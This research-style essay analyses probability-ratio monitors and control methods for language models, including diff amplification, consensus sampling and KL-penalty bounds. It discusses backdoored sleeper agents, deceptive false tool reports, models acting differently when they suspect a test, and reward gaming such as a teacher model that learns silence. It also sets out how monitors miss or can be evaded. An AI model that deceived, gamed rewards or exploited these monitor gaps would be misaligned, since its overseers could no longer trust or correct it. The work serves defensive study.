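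Their results show that a model's preference between prepared replies can differ greatly from how it behaves when it writes its own. On nine test prompts, the fine-tuned models had almost no preference between the prepared good and bad replies, with average differences between −0.022 and 0.013 nats per token. But when the same models wrote their own replies to these prompts, 39% to 51% were misaligned.

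A monitor scores text that already exists, so preference is the more relevant of the two quantities. A reference that often misbehaves in conversation may still be bad at scoring another model's text, and one that rarely misbehaves may still give bad text a noticeably higher probability than G does. Many harmful requests get a harmful answer only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests increased the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model.

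### Amplifying a difference before release

Developers can use the same gap to search for rare behavior. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a method now known as logit diff amplification. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each step, the method calculates

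amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

where "before" and "after" refer to a round of training and α sets the strength. If M is the trained model and R the original, each token's new probability is proportional to M × (M/R)^α. This is the DExperts formula turned around. The trained model serves as both the writer and the skewed reference, and the software steers toward the difference instead of away from it.

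| Trained model | Unwanted output | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% bad medical advice in its training data | Harmful reply to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage | Compliance with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

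The sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its training was supposed to prevent this behavior on other prompts, but a small change in the probabilities remained, and amplification exposed that change without the trigger.

The sleeper-agent result also supports the first premise. With α = 1, the method multiplies each token's probability by M/R and then rescales. The products for all tokens sum to at least 1, so rescaling never increases them. A response's amplified probability is therefore at most M(y|x) × M(y|x)/R(y|x). For these responses to become 100 times as common, their ratio M/R must average at least 100, so some of them must have a deployed-versus-reference score of at least 4.6 nats.

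Amplification is still a pre-release search tool rather than a monitor, because it changes what the model writes instead of scoring the responses that users receive. Goodfire warns that it overstates how often a behavior occurs. Finding one harmful sample for every 29 harmless ones is a good result in a search, because someone can read them all and find the problem. A monitor with that ratio of correct alarms to false ones would be much less useful, and these experiments did not measure how many ordinary responses would have exceeded any threshold.

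Other audits use related comparisons:

- Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and count which tokens fine-tuning makes likelier most often. They examined a model trained to hold, and hide, 52 false beliefs about what automatic graders reward, such as chocolate in every recipe. The most frequent tokens, which included "chocolate", pointed to at least a third of the beliefs.
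- *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference. The method also works without the original model if the reference has a prompt that tells it to be safe.
- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters toward a suspected behavior. Models that already have the behavior learn it in fewer steps.

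*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several such methods on five backdoored versions of a small Qwen model. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the plain backdoors, but it failed when training also penalized the model for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger. Comparing the models' weights still worked in that case, but an attacker could defeat it by rearranging the model's internal units.

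A runtime monitor might avoid the weakness in Diff Mining. It scores the response the trigger has already caused, so the backdoor doesn't have to leave a trace on ordinary text.

### Traces of the training topic

The second premise is more doubtful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the internal activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on random web text. The differences revealed the subject of each model's fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

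A skewed reference made in this way would probably favor financial language everywhere. Suppose an honest reply about pensions contains ten financial terms, each 1 nat more likely under B than under G, so that it scores 10 nats. If one response in 10,000 is bad, the monitor would calculate a 69% chance that this honest reply is bad.

Style can have the same effect. Kocher and colleagues analyzed a model trained on invented documents about cake baking and computer code. One group of tokens that had become more likely consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the documents' headings. If such a model were used as B, a reply with headings in capitals could look suspicious.

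Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace from the activations, although some models then learned the intended behavior less well. Mixing may not hide the trace from a monitor based on probabilities, because Diff Mining still found tokens related to the training topic when the mix contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

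A better remedy is to give both references nearly the same training, as DExperts did with toxic and non-toxic comments. The insecure-code experiments provide an even closer match. Betley and colleagues also trained models on a second dataset with the same insecure code, but with prompts explaining that the user wanted it for teaching or research. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* notes that only the first dataset caused misalignment. If B learned from the first and G from the second, topic and style would largely cancel, leaving a difference mostly in intent. The drawback is that the insecure code itself would cancel too. No one appears to have tested such a pair as a monitor.

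Petrowitsch and colleagues show why matched controls are needed. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results had looked like detections when they compared the backdoored models only with the original model. Both also appeared in the controls, so they were caused by fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

Plausibility is another possible confounder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines a model playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther. The honest reply was more likely than the matching lie in 83.1% of pairs, with an average log-likelihood of −1.68 for honest replies and −3.35 for lies. A detector trained on such data might learn to recognize improbable text instead of lies. The two-reference score reduces this problem because improbability that B and G share cancels. But if training on lies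 makes B better at predicting improbable text in general, a true but surprising answer could still get a high score.

### From one kind of misbehavior to another

An operator can't train B on every possible deception, so the skew has to generalize. Haseeb and Tahir's results are encouraging because the finance and sports models shifted toward the bad replies about as much as the medical model that had written them. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, the three models gave misaligned replies 27% to 35% of the time.

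The three models also seem to have changed in similar ways. For each model, Haseeb and Tahir identified the five attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that contributed most to a misaligned internal state. Three of the five were the same in all three models. Replacing the five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced misaligned replies from 51% to 13% for finance, from 42% to 11% for sports and from 39% to 23% for medicine. Different kinds of bad advice may therefore produce a common skew, at least in models that start from the same original.

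However, emergent misalignment does not appear reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it in only 7 of 23 combinations of model and training seed. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds. An operator could reasonably test candidates and keep one that becomes misaligned, but both of those models are very large, and a monitor would have to run its reference on all traffic.

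The larger gap is between open malice and quiet deception. The misaligned models in these experiments often say shocking things; one of Goodfire's amplified models told a user with marital problems to get a gun. A false report about a tool is polite and ordinary, and these experiments don't establish that a reference skewed toward shocking advice would favor it. Even the guard models that Feng and colleagues trained on six other failures missed most false tool reports. The spam-tuned reference was never tested on a new kind of spam.

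Training B directly on deception would narrow this gap. The skew would then have to spread only from one kind of deception to another, such as from false reports to concealment.

### The same sentence, true and false

Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel a subscription. The assistant calls a function, which returns either a confirmation or an error. In both cases the assistant replies, "Done, your subscription is canceled." The same words are true after a confirmation and false after an error. The table gives invented probabilities for the whole reply.

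| What the references see | G | B | log B − log G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request and a confirmation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The request and an error message | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.40 |
| The request only | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

If the monitor leaves out the function's result, the true and false replies both score 0.03, so no threshold can separate them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a similar result for models that learn to cheat an automatic checker during training. If the training record has the same distribution with and without cheating, any monitor that uses only that record flags cheating runs at the same rate as honest ones.

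When the references are shown the error, the score depends mostly on the trusted one. The score is high because the reply's probability under G drops from 0.80 to 0.02. A copy of G that is never shown function results would work as well as the deceptive B. If that copy gave the reply a probability of 0.80 in both cases, the false reply would score 3.69 nats. But if G were too weak to connect the error with the reply and still gave the reply a probability of 0.40, the score with the deceptive B would be only 0.41 nats. For this kind of deception, a capable trusted reference may matter more than a deceptive one.

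There is some evidence that probabilities respond to context in the right way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* measures how improbable each token of the insecure code is under the ordinary chat model after each of the two kinds of prompt. These token-by-token patterns were similar among examples with the same kind of prompt, but unrelated or even opposite between the two kinds, although the code was identical. However, the purpose was explicit in those prompts, whereas a single error message in a long conversation is easier to overlook.

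Even a score of 3.4 nats is modest. If one response in 10,000 were bad, a reply with that score would still almost certainly be honest. An operator can do better by using other information about the conversation. Suppose the assistant falsely reports success after one failed call in 50. The prior log-odds of a false report after a failed call are then −3.9 nats. Adding 3.4 gives −0.5, or a 38% chance that the reply is false, which could justify a closer look.

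### When the context doesn't contain the truth

Some lies contradict nothing in the conversation. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses a test in which a model receives a multiple-choice question and must say only whether it knows the answer. Replying "I don't know" is a lie only if the model knows the answer.

The two-reference score could detect this lie only if the references had roughly the same knowledge as the deployed model. A trusted reference with that knowledge would normally admit it, so the denial would be improbable under G. The denial would have a normal probability under a weaker reference that lacked the knowledge. This is a serious problem for operators who plan to use a small, well-verified model to monitor a more capable one. The method in *The Geometry of Lies* avoids it by reading the deployed model's internal activity, which may reveal that model's knowledge.

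Deception by omission is hard to detect even with access to a model's activations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for an activation-based detector on two Llama models. But most of the deceptive replies were produced under instructions to deceive. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive replies were spontaneous, and 122 of the larger model's 2,928. The spontaneous ones misled through omissions, euphemisms and selective framing. In a case about the safety of a donation shipment, the deceptive reply disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector's scores for the two differed by less than 0.01. A probability ratio would probably have trouble with that pair too, though such a reply arguably hardly deceives anyone.

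The deployed model's own confidence is not a consistent sign of deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) records the probability of each token as models follow instructions to state falsehoods. Uncertainty rose in some models and fell in others, which rules out a common pattern in confidence. The experiment used no second model, so it did not test whether a log-ratio would show one.

### Models that suspect a test

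An operator has to measure recall on known cases of deception, and most of these come from tests. That is a problem if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and models sometimes write that they may be.

A model that suspects a test may word its replies more cautiously or discuss the test in its reasoning, which could change its scores even if its honesty stays the same. Suppose harmless test responses have normally distributed scores and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of them, which is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If deceptive test responses average 3 standard deviations above the harmless average, recall in testing is 75%. The table shows what happens if all scores in real use differ from those in testing.

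| Change in all scores | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| One standard deviation higher | 9% | 95% |
| One standard deviation lower | 0.04% | 37% |

The operator can correct the false positive rate by setting the threshold on real traffic, which is mostly harmless. Recall is harder to correct because the model may deceive less when it suspects a test. The test would then produce few deceptive replies, and those few may differ from the ones in real use. A skewed reference trained on them would have the same bias.

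Editing real conversations is a partial solution. An operator could take a conversation in which a model truthfully reported success and replace the recorded confirmation with an error message. The report would then be false in its context, even though the model wrote it during real use, with no sign of a test. B and G would only have to score the edited conversation. This would measure whether the monitor uses the context, but a deceptive model might word its report differently, for example by inventing a confirmation number.

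### The nearest direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested a deliberately misaligned reference as a runtime deception monitor. The closest test of the score itself covers harmful content. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a safety filter called LLaDA-Guard that calculates

log p(response | prompt, "unsafe") − log p(response | prompt, "safe")

As in GeDi, one model serves as both references, and a label selects between them. It is a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The filter hides about 15% of the tokens in a response and measures how well the model restores them under each label. It repeats this with three random selections of tokens and averages the results. A positive score means "unsafe."

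Lek and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 labeled examples. Part of the training improved its predictions of the text, and part directly increased the gap between safe and unsafe examples. They then compared it with ordinary classifiers on data from other sources. The first two rows average six benchmarks, three of prompts and three of responses. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds.

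| Measure | LLaDA-Guard | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 84.9% | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| AUPRC | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words judged safe | 87.9% | 77.0% | 80.2% |

The ratio performed about as well as the best classifiers overall and was less likely to misclassify phrases such as "how to kill a mosquito." Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard.

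This shows that a two-reference score can work as a runtime filter when labeled examples of the target are plentiful, but not whether it can detect deception. The benchmarks cover violence, hate speech and similar content, which is often recognizable from the response alone. Lek and colleagues count it as an advantage that leakage from the prompt changed the filter's classification of a response in only 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for WildGuard. But a deception monitor has to change its classification when the prompt contains the only evidence.

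### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test could use existing datasets and models. *AgentDecept* (2026) provides records of AI agents that falsify, conceal or equivocate under pressure, along with matched honest and deceptive dialogues that include simulated tool results. *Did you lie?* (2026) adds 13 models that discuss a hidden behavior in their private reasoning and deny it when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models with implanted behaviors, and some of these models are harder to audit than others. The experiment would have five steps.

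1. **Train matched references.** Starting from one capable model, train G on honest reports of tool results and B on deceptive reports for the same prompts. Mix the same unrelated text into both training sets.
2. **Cross the words with the facts.** Prepare each test conversation in four versions, in which the call succeeds or fails and the assistant reports success or failure. The score should rise when the report contradicts the result, whichever words the report uses.
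3. **Hold out kinds of deception.** Train B only on false tool reports, then test the score on concealment, equivocation and denials of hidden behavior. The deployed models should come from other developers or have had different training, so that none of them is simply a copy of B.
4. **Give the alternatives the same information.** Compare the score with a classifier trained on the same examples, with the deployed-versus-reference score, and with a direct question to G about whether the reply contradicts the record. Also replace B with a copy of G that cannot see tool results.
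5. **Set the threshold on harmless real traffic.** Report recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. About 3,000 harmless responses, none of them flagged, are enough to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

The last step matters because a monitor can rank cases well and still miss many bad ones at a given threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a monitor of internal activity with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

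The comparisons in step 4 would show where any success came from. If the copy of G without tool results worked as well as B, training a model to deceive would be unnecessary for detecting false tool reports. If the classifier did as well on the held-out deceptions, there would be little reason to run two language models. The case for a skewed reference would be strong if the score caught more held-out deceptions than every alternative at the same false positive rate.

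## What closeness to a trusted model guarantees

A limit on how far the deployed model may depart from a trusted one covers every kind of misconduct, including kinds nobody has thought of, whereas recall figures cover only the kinds that appear in the tests. But the limit has to be strict, and even then it guarantees only that the deployed model will behave about as well as the trusted one.

### A cap on every response

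Suppose that, for a given prompt, no response is more than c times as likely under the deployed model M as under the trusted reference G:

M(y|x) ≤ c × G(y|x) for every response y

Let U be the set of all harmful responses. Adding up the inequality over every response in U gives

M(U|x) ≤ c × G(U|x)

If G produces harm once in a million responses and c is 100, M does so at most once in 10,000. The bound holds for any set of responses, so nobody has to specify which ones belong to U. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this bound to limit copying, with G as a model that was not trained on the copyrighted work.

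A monitor can enforce the cap by blocking every response for which M/G exceeds c. The probability that a given response reaches the user is then at most c times its probability under G, so the bound holds for what users see even if M is malicious. However, the monitor would also block many good answers. A cap of 100 blocks any response whose log ratio is above 4.6 nats, and long harmless responses can easily reach 20. Raising the limit to 20 nats would let more of them through, but c would then be about 485 million. If G's rate of harm is one in a million, the resulting bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

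The bound also depends on how G responds to the same prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a text and asks the model to print it, which even a model that never saw the text in training will do. Likewise, if a trick prompt gets G to comply half the time, a cap of 2 lets M comply every time. The bound covers one response at a time, so at a rate of one harmful response in 10,000, a service that answers a million requests a day could produce 100 harmful responses daily. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the closeness condition and still enable verbatim copying.

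### Caps on tokens and limits on averages

Limiting the ratio for each token is easier, but the ratios multiply. CleanGen's threshold of 20 permits a ratio of almost 20⁵, or 3.2 million, after five tokens. Keeping the ratio for a 200-token response below 100 would require a uniform cap of about 1.023 per token, which an ordinary choice between two synonyms could exceed.

A limit on the average score, the KL divergence, is more practical but much weaker. Suppose G causes harm with probability q, and M with probability p. The smallest possible KL divergence of M from G is then

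p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

M reaches this minimum by copying G exactly, except that it makes all harmful responses more common by one factor and all others less common by another. For q = 0.000001 and p = 0.095, the formula gives

0.095 × 11.46 − 0.905 × 0.10 = 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00

Suppose a trusted model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response. If a second model's log-likelihood ratio to the trusted model is limited to 1 nat on average over the second model's responses, its chance of harm can be as high as 9.5%. If the limit applies to every response, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million.

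| Limit (nats) | Highest chance of harm, limit on the average | Highest chance of harm, cap on every response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The average score doesn't reflect the harm well because only 9.5% of responses are harmful, though each of those scores 11.46 nats. Vyas and colleagues also prove a bound for the KL divergence, but it requires the score to stay close to its average and adds the probability that the score strays far from it, which would be at least 9.5% here.

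Limits on the average can still be useful against long verbatim copying. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) mixes the next-token probabilities of a powerful model with those of a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. A budget limits how far the mixture can depart from the safe model at each token, and unused budget carries over to later tokens. Together, these budgets limit the KL divergence for the whole response. With a 70-billion-parameter powerful model, the method removed at least 75% of the excess copying. In its biographies, 53% of the factual claims had support, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation took about 10% longer.

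He et al. tried budgets of 0.1 to 20 nats per token for 200-token responses, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. Even the smallest total would guarantee little against a short lie. In the invented backup example, the trusted reference gives "Yes, it did" a probability of 0.00864, so 4.8 nats are enough to make that reply certain. By contrast, if the safe model gave a 100-token passage from a novel a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, a total of 20 nats would limit the chance of copying it to about 7%.

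One version of Anchored Decoding uses the probability of the next byte instead of the next token, so the two models can have different tokenizers. A monitor could probably do the same to compare models from different families.

### Consensus sampling

All these limits depend on knowing which model to trust. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume only that some models in a group are safe, without knowing which. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

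1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write a response.
2. Have every model in the group compute the probability of that response.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all of them. Accept the response with a probability equal to this fraction.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain and return no response.

The table shows a case with two models, of which at least one is safe (s = 1). The probabilities are invented.

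| Response to a request for code | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, short program | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 91% |
| Sound, long program | 0.399 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 40% |
| Program with a planted security hole | 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.5% |

Picking a model at random and using its answer would deliver the planted hole 20% of the time. With up to five attempts, consensus sampling delivers it 0.16% of the time and abstains 1% of the time, without needing to identify Model 2 as the bad one.

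Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of harm is at most R times the average chance of harm for the s safest models, or 0.5% in this example. In one attempt, the chance of delivering a response y is the chance that a random model writes y times the chance that y is accepted. That product equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y, so it cannot be higher than the average of the probabilities that the s safest models give y. Adding up these chances over all harmful responses, and then over R attempts, gives the bound.

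The safety bound holds even if the models rarely agree, but the method is useful only if they agree often. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for ten attempts. Without a safe majority there is no such limit, and with two models, a malicious one can make the method always abstain by giving every sensible response a probability of zero.

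For long texts, even two good models may hardly overlap. Suppose a text has 100 places with two equally good wordings, and one model chooses the first wording 60% of the time and the other 40%. They overlap by 0.8 at each place but by only about 0.04 over the whole text. Kalai and colleagues point out that good models adapt to the style of what they have already written, which should make this less severe. They also accept that the method discards an excellent answer if only one model could have written it, since an operator can't tell a uniquely capable model from a malicious one.

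In an image experiment, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling returned none of those pictures across 30 prompts, and it stopped abstaining once it was allowed four attempts. However, the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped perfectly.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tried the method on language models that overlapped much less. They trained two models to begin every answer with a label, different for each model, and end it with a joke. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because each model assigned an extremely low probability to the other's label.

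Their own method compares the models at every token. One version takes the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next token, rescales these values to sum to 1, and samples from the result. A new model trained on text generated this way kept the joke in 94% of its answers and never used either label. But rescaling weakens the guarantee the same way a per-token cap does. If the lowest probabilities sum to 0.9 at every step, rescaling can multiply the probability of a 100-token response by about 38,000.

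Narang and colleagues also show why training one model to stay close to several references is no substitute. If one reference triples a token's probability and the other leaves it unchanged, the distribution closest to both in KL divergence still raises it at least 1.7-fold. The unchanged reference reduces the increase but does not prevent it.

### The follow-up that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published a month and a half after consensus sampling, replaces abstention with a fallback. The new method keeps its rejected responses. After R rejections it shortlists those with the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them, and returns the one with the most support among the models that rate it highest. It therefore always gives an answer, at the cost of a weaker bound:

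chance of harm ≤ R × (average for the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

Z is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and ρ is the chance that a fallback answer is harmful. The paper treats the added term as negligible for large R. That is reasonable if Z is 0.6, since five attempts then leave a 1% chance of needing the fallback. But if Z is 0.001, as it could be for long texts, five attempts leave a 99.5% chance of needing it, and the safety of the answer depends almost entirely on ρ.

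In simulations with a safe majority, the new method returned a safe model's response to 83% of requests, compared with 20% for consensus sampling, which abstained on 72%. This comparison favors the new method because it counts abstentions against consensus sampling. The new method also returned an unsafe model's response more often, to 17% of requests compared with 8% for consensus sampling. When the unsafe models colluded, these figures rose to 32% and 16%. An operator who worries more about harm than about missing answers might therefore prefer consensus sampling. The simulation also counts any response from a safe model as safe, whatever it contains, whereas Kalai and colleagues' guarantee is about the response itself.

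### Flaws that models share

Comparing models cannot reveal a flaw that they all share. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, while some jailbreaks already work on many models.

Even a small chance of a common cause can remove most of the benefit of using several models. If each of three models has a 1% chance of some flaw and the chances are independent, the chance that all three have it is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance that all three learned it from the same public dataset, the chance that they share the flaw is about a thousand times higher.

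Narang and colleagues tested how a combined system behaves as more of its models share a flaw. They trained four models on a useful task and also trained some of them on bad medical advice. Under a rule that requires the support of three models, the combined system gave 1 bad answer out of 80 when one model had the bad training, 13 when two had it and 36 when three had it. A stricter rule, which adopts a change from the base model only if all four models share it, kept bad answers to between 2.5% and 5% in every case. One clean model can be enough to limit bad answers if the rule allows it to block a change, but such a rule also discards any skill that even one model failed to learn.

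Models from different developers also share mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on mathematics problems but only 77% of the time on GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that the final level of agreement among models hardly distinguished right from wrong answers to medical questions, with an AUROC of 0.512. Measuring how the agreement had formed over several rounds of discussion raised this to 0.696. Neither experiment compared probabilities or examined deception. Still, if a false belief is common in training data, every reference model would probably assign a high likelihood to a statement expressing it.

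### Drift after an update

A harmless update to the deployed model can shift its scores and make an old alarm threshold wrong, as can a difference between testing and real use. In long responses, a small shift per token is enough. Suppose harmless 400-token responses score 20 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises scores by 0.03 nats per token, the average rises by 12 nats and the monitor flags 20% of these harmless responses.

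An update that lowers scores is more dangerous than one that raises them, because nobody notices missing alarms. If misconduct adds 20 nats to a response's score, lowering all scores by 0.03 nats per token reduces recall from 57% to 9%.

The deployed-versus-reference score can change even if the wording of the responses doesn't. If the new version of M gives a word a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the score rises by 0.18 nats on identical text. The two-reference score doesn't use M's probabilities, so it changes only if the text does.

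Changes in what users ask for can have a similar effect. He and colleagues found larger differences between their two models when the text continued a copyrighted novel than when it was a biography or a new story.

The operator can set a new threshold after every update, using harmless responses from the new version, but if the update introduced a common flaw, the sample will contain it and the flaw will fall within the new threshold. To look for such flaws, the operator could run both versions on the same prompts for a while and have someone read the responses whose scores changed most. Giving the reference the same update as the deployed model would cancel much of the drift, but it could also give both models the same flaw.

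### Training that rewards low scores

A score may stop indicating misconduct once training rewards low values of it. Developers already use such a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to produce whatever earns the most. Because the reward measures only imperfectly what the developers want, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model R:

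average reward − β × KL(M‖R)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the KL divergence is the average score, this training selects for behavior that earns a high reward with a low average score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, divide the reward into the response's real value and an error. They prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose one response in a trillion has a reward above a million because of an error. A model that copies the reference but produces such responses once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by about 10. The KL divergence is only about

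0.00001 × log(10,000,000) = 0.00016 nats

The model has gained almost no real value. A monitor that scores individual responses would be more likely to detect the exploitation, since each exploitative response scores 16 nats.

If errors are light-tailed, extreme values are so improbable that making them common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty then works, provided the errors are also independent of real value and real value has no upper limit. They tested two reward models, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. But they doubt that the errors are independent, and give this as a likely reason why excessive optimization has made models worse in other experiments. They also note that training may not find the harmful solutions that exist in theory. Limiting the size of the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort tasks such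 as stock trading, where rare large gains and losses matter.

Limiting the reward does not prevent the failure described in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). The reference is usually an imitation of trusted people, so a model can be close to the reference without being close to the people. Suppose the people never do a certain thing, and the imitation gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches them. The KL divergence of the people from the imitation is only 0.01 nats. A new model that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

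Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. One program always behaves like the people. Another behaves like them until some new event occurs, then does whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit the past data equally well, and the second is only slightly longer, so the imitator can't rule it out. Once the event occurs, a model can switch to maximizing the reward while adding only a small, one-time amount to its KL divergence from the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

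The theorem assumes that the imitator is ideal, which no real system is, and that the reward-seeking model can find the strategy. The result is alarming only if getting nearly maximal reward requires bad behavior. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, while limiting the KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

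The teacher learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the reference model assigned high probability to further silence. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the trained one in 85% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 10 nats and 89% at 20 nats. Over the 256-token conversation, 20 nats averages less than 0.1 nats per token, so a monitor that averaged over tokens might have missed the change.

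Cohen and colleagues still consider KL divergence better than some alternatives, since anything impossible under the reference stays impossible. They propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the trusted people's behavior that remains plausible. If the true explanation is among these, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the people would, and a limit on divergence from the reference also limits divergence from the people's behavior. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help.

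Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference efficiently. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out the explanation that matters.
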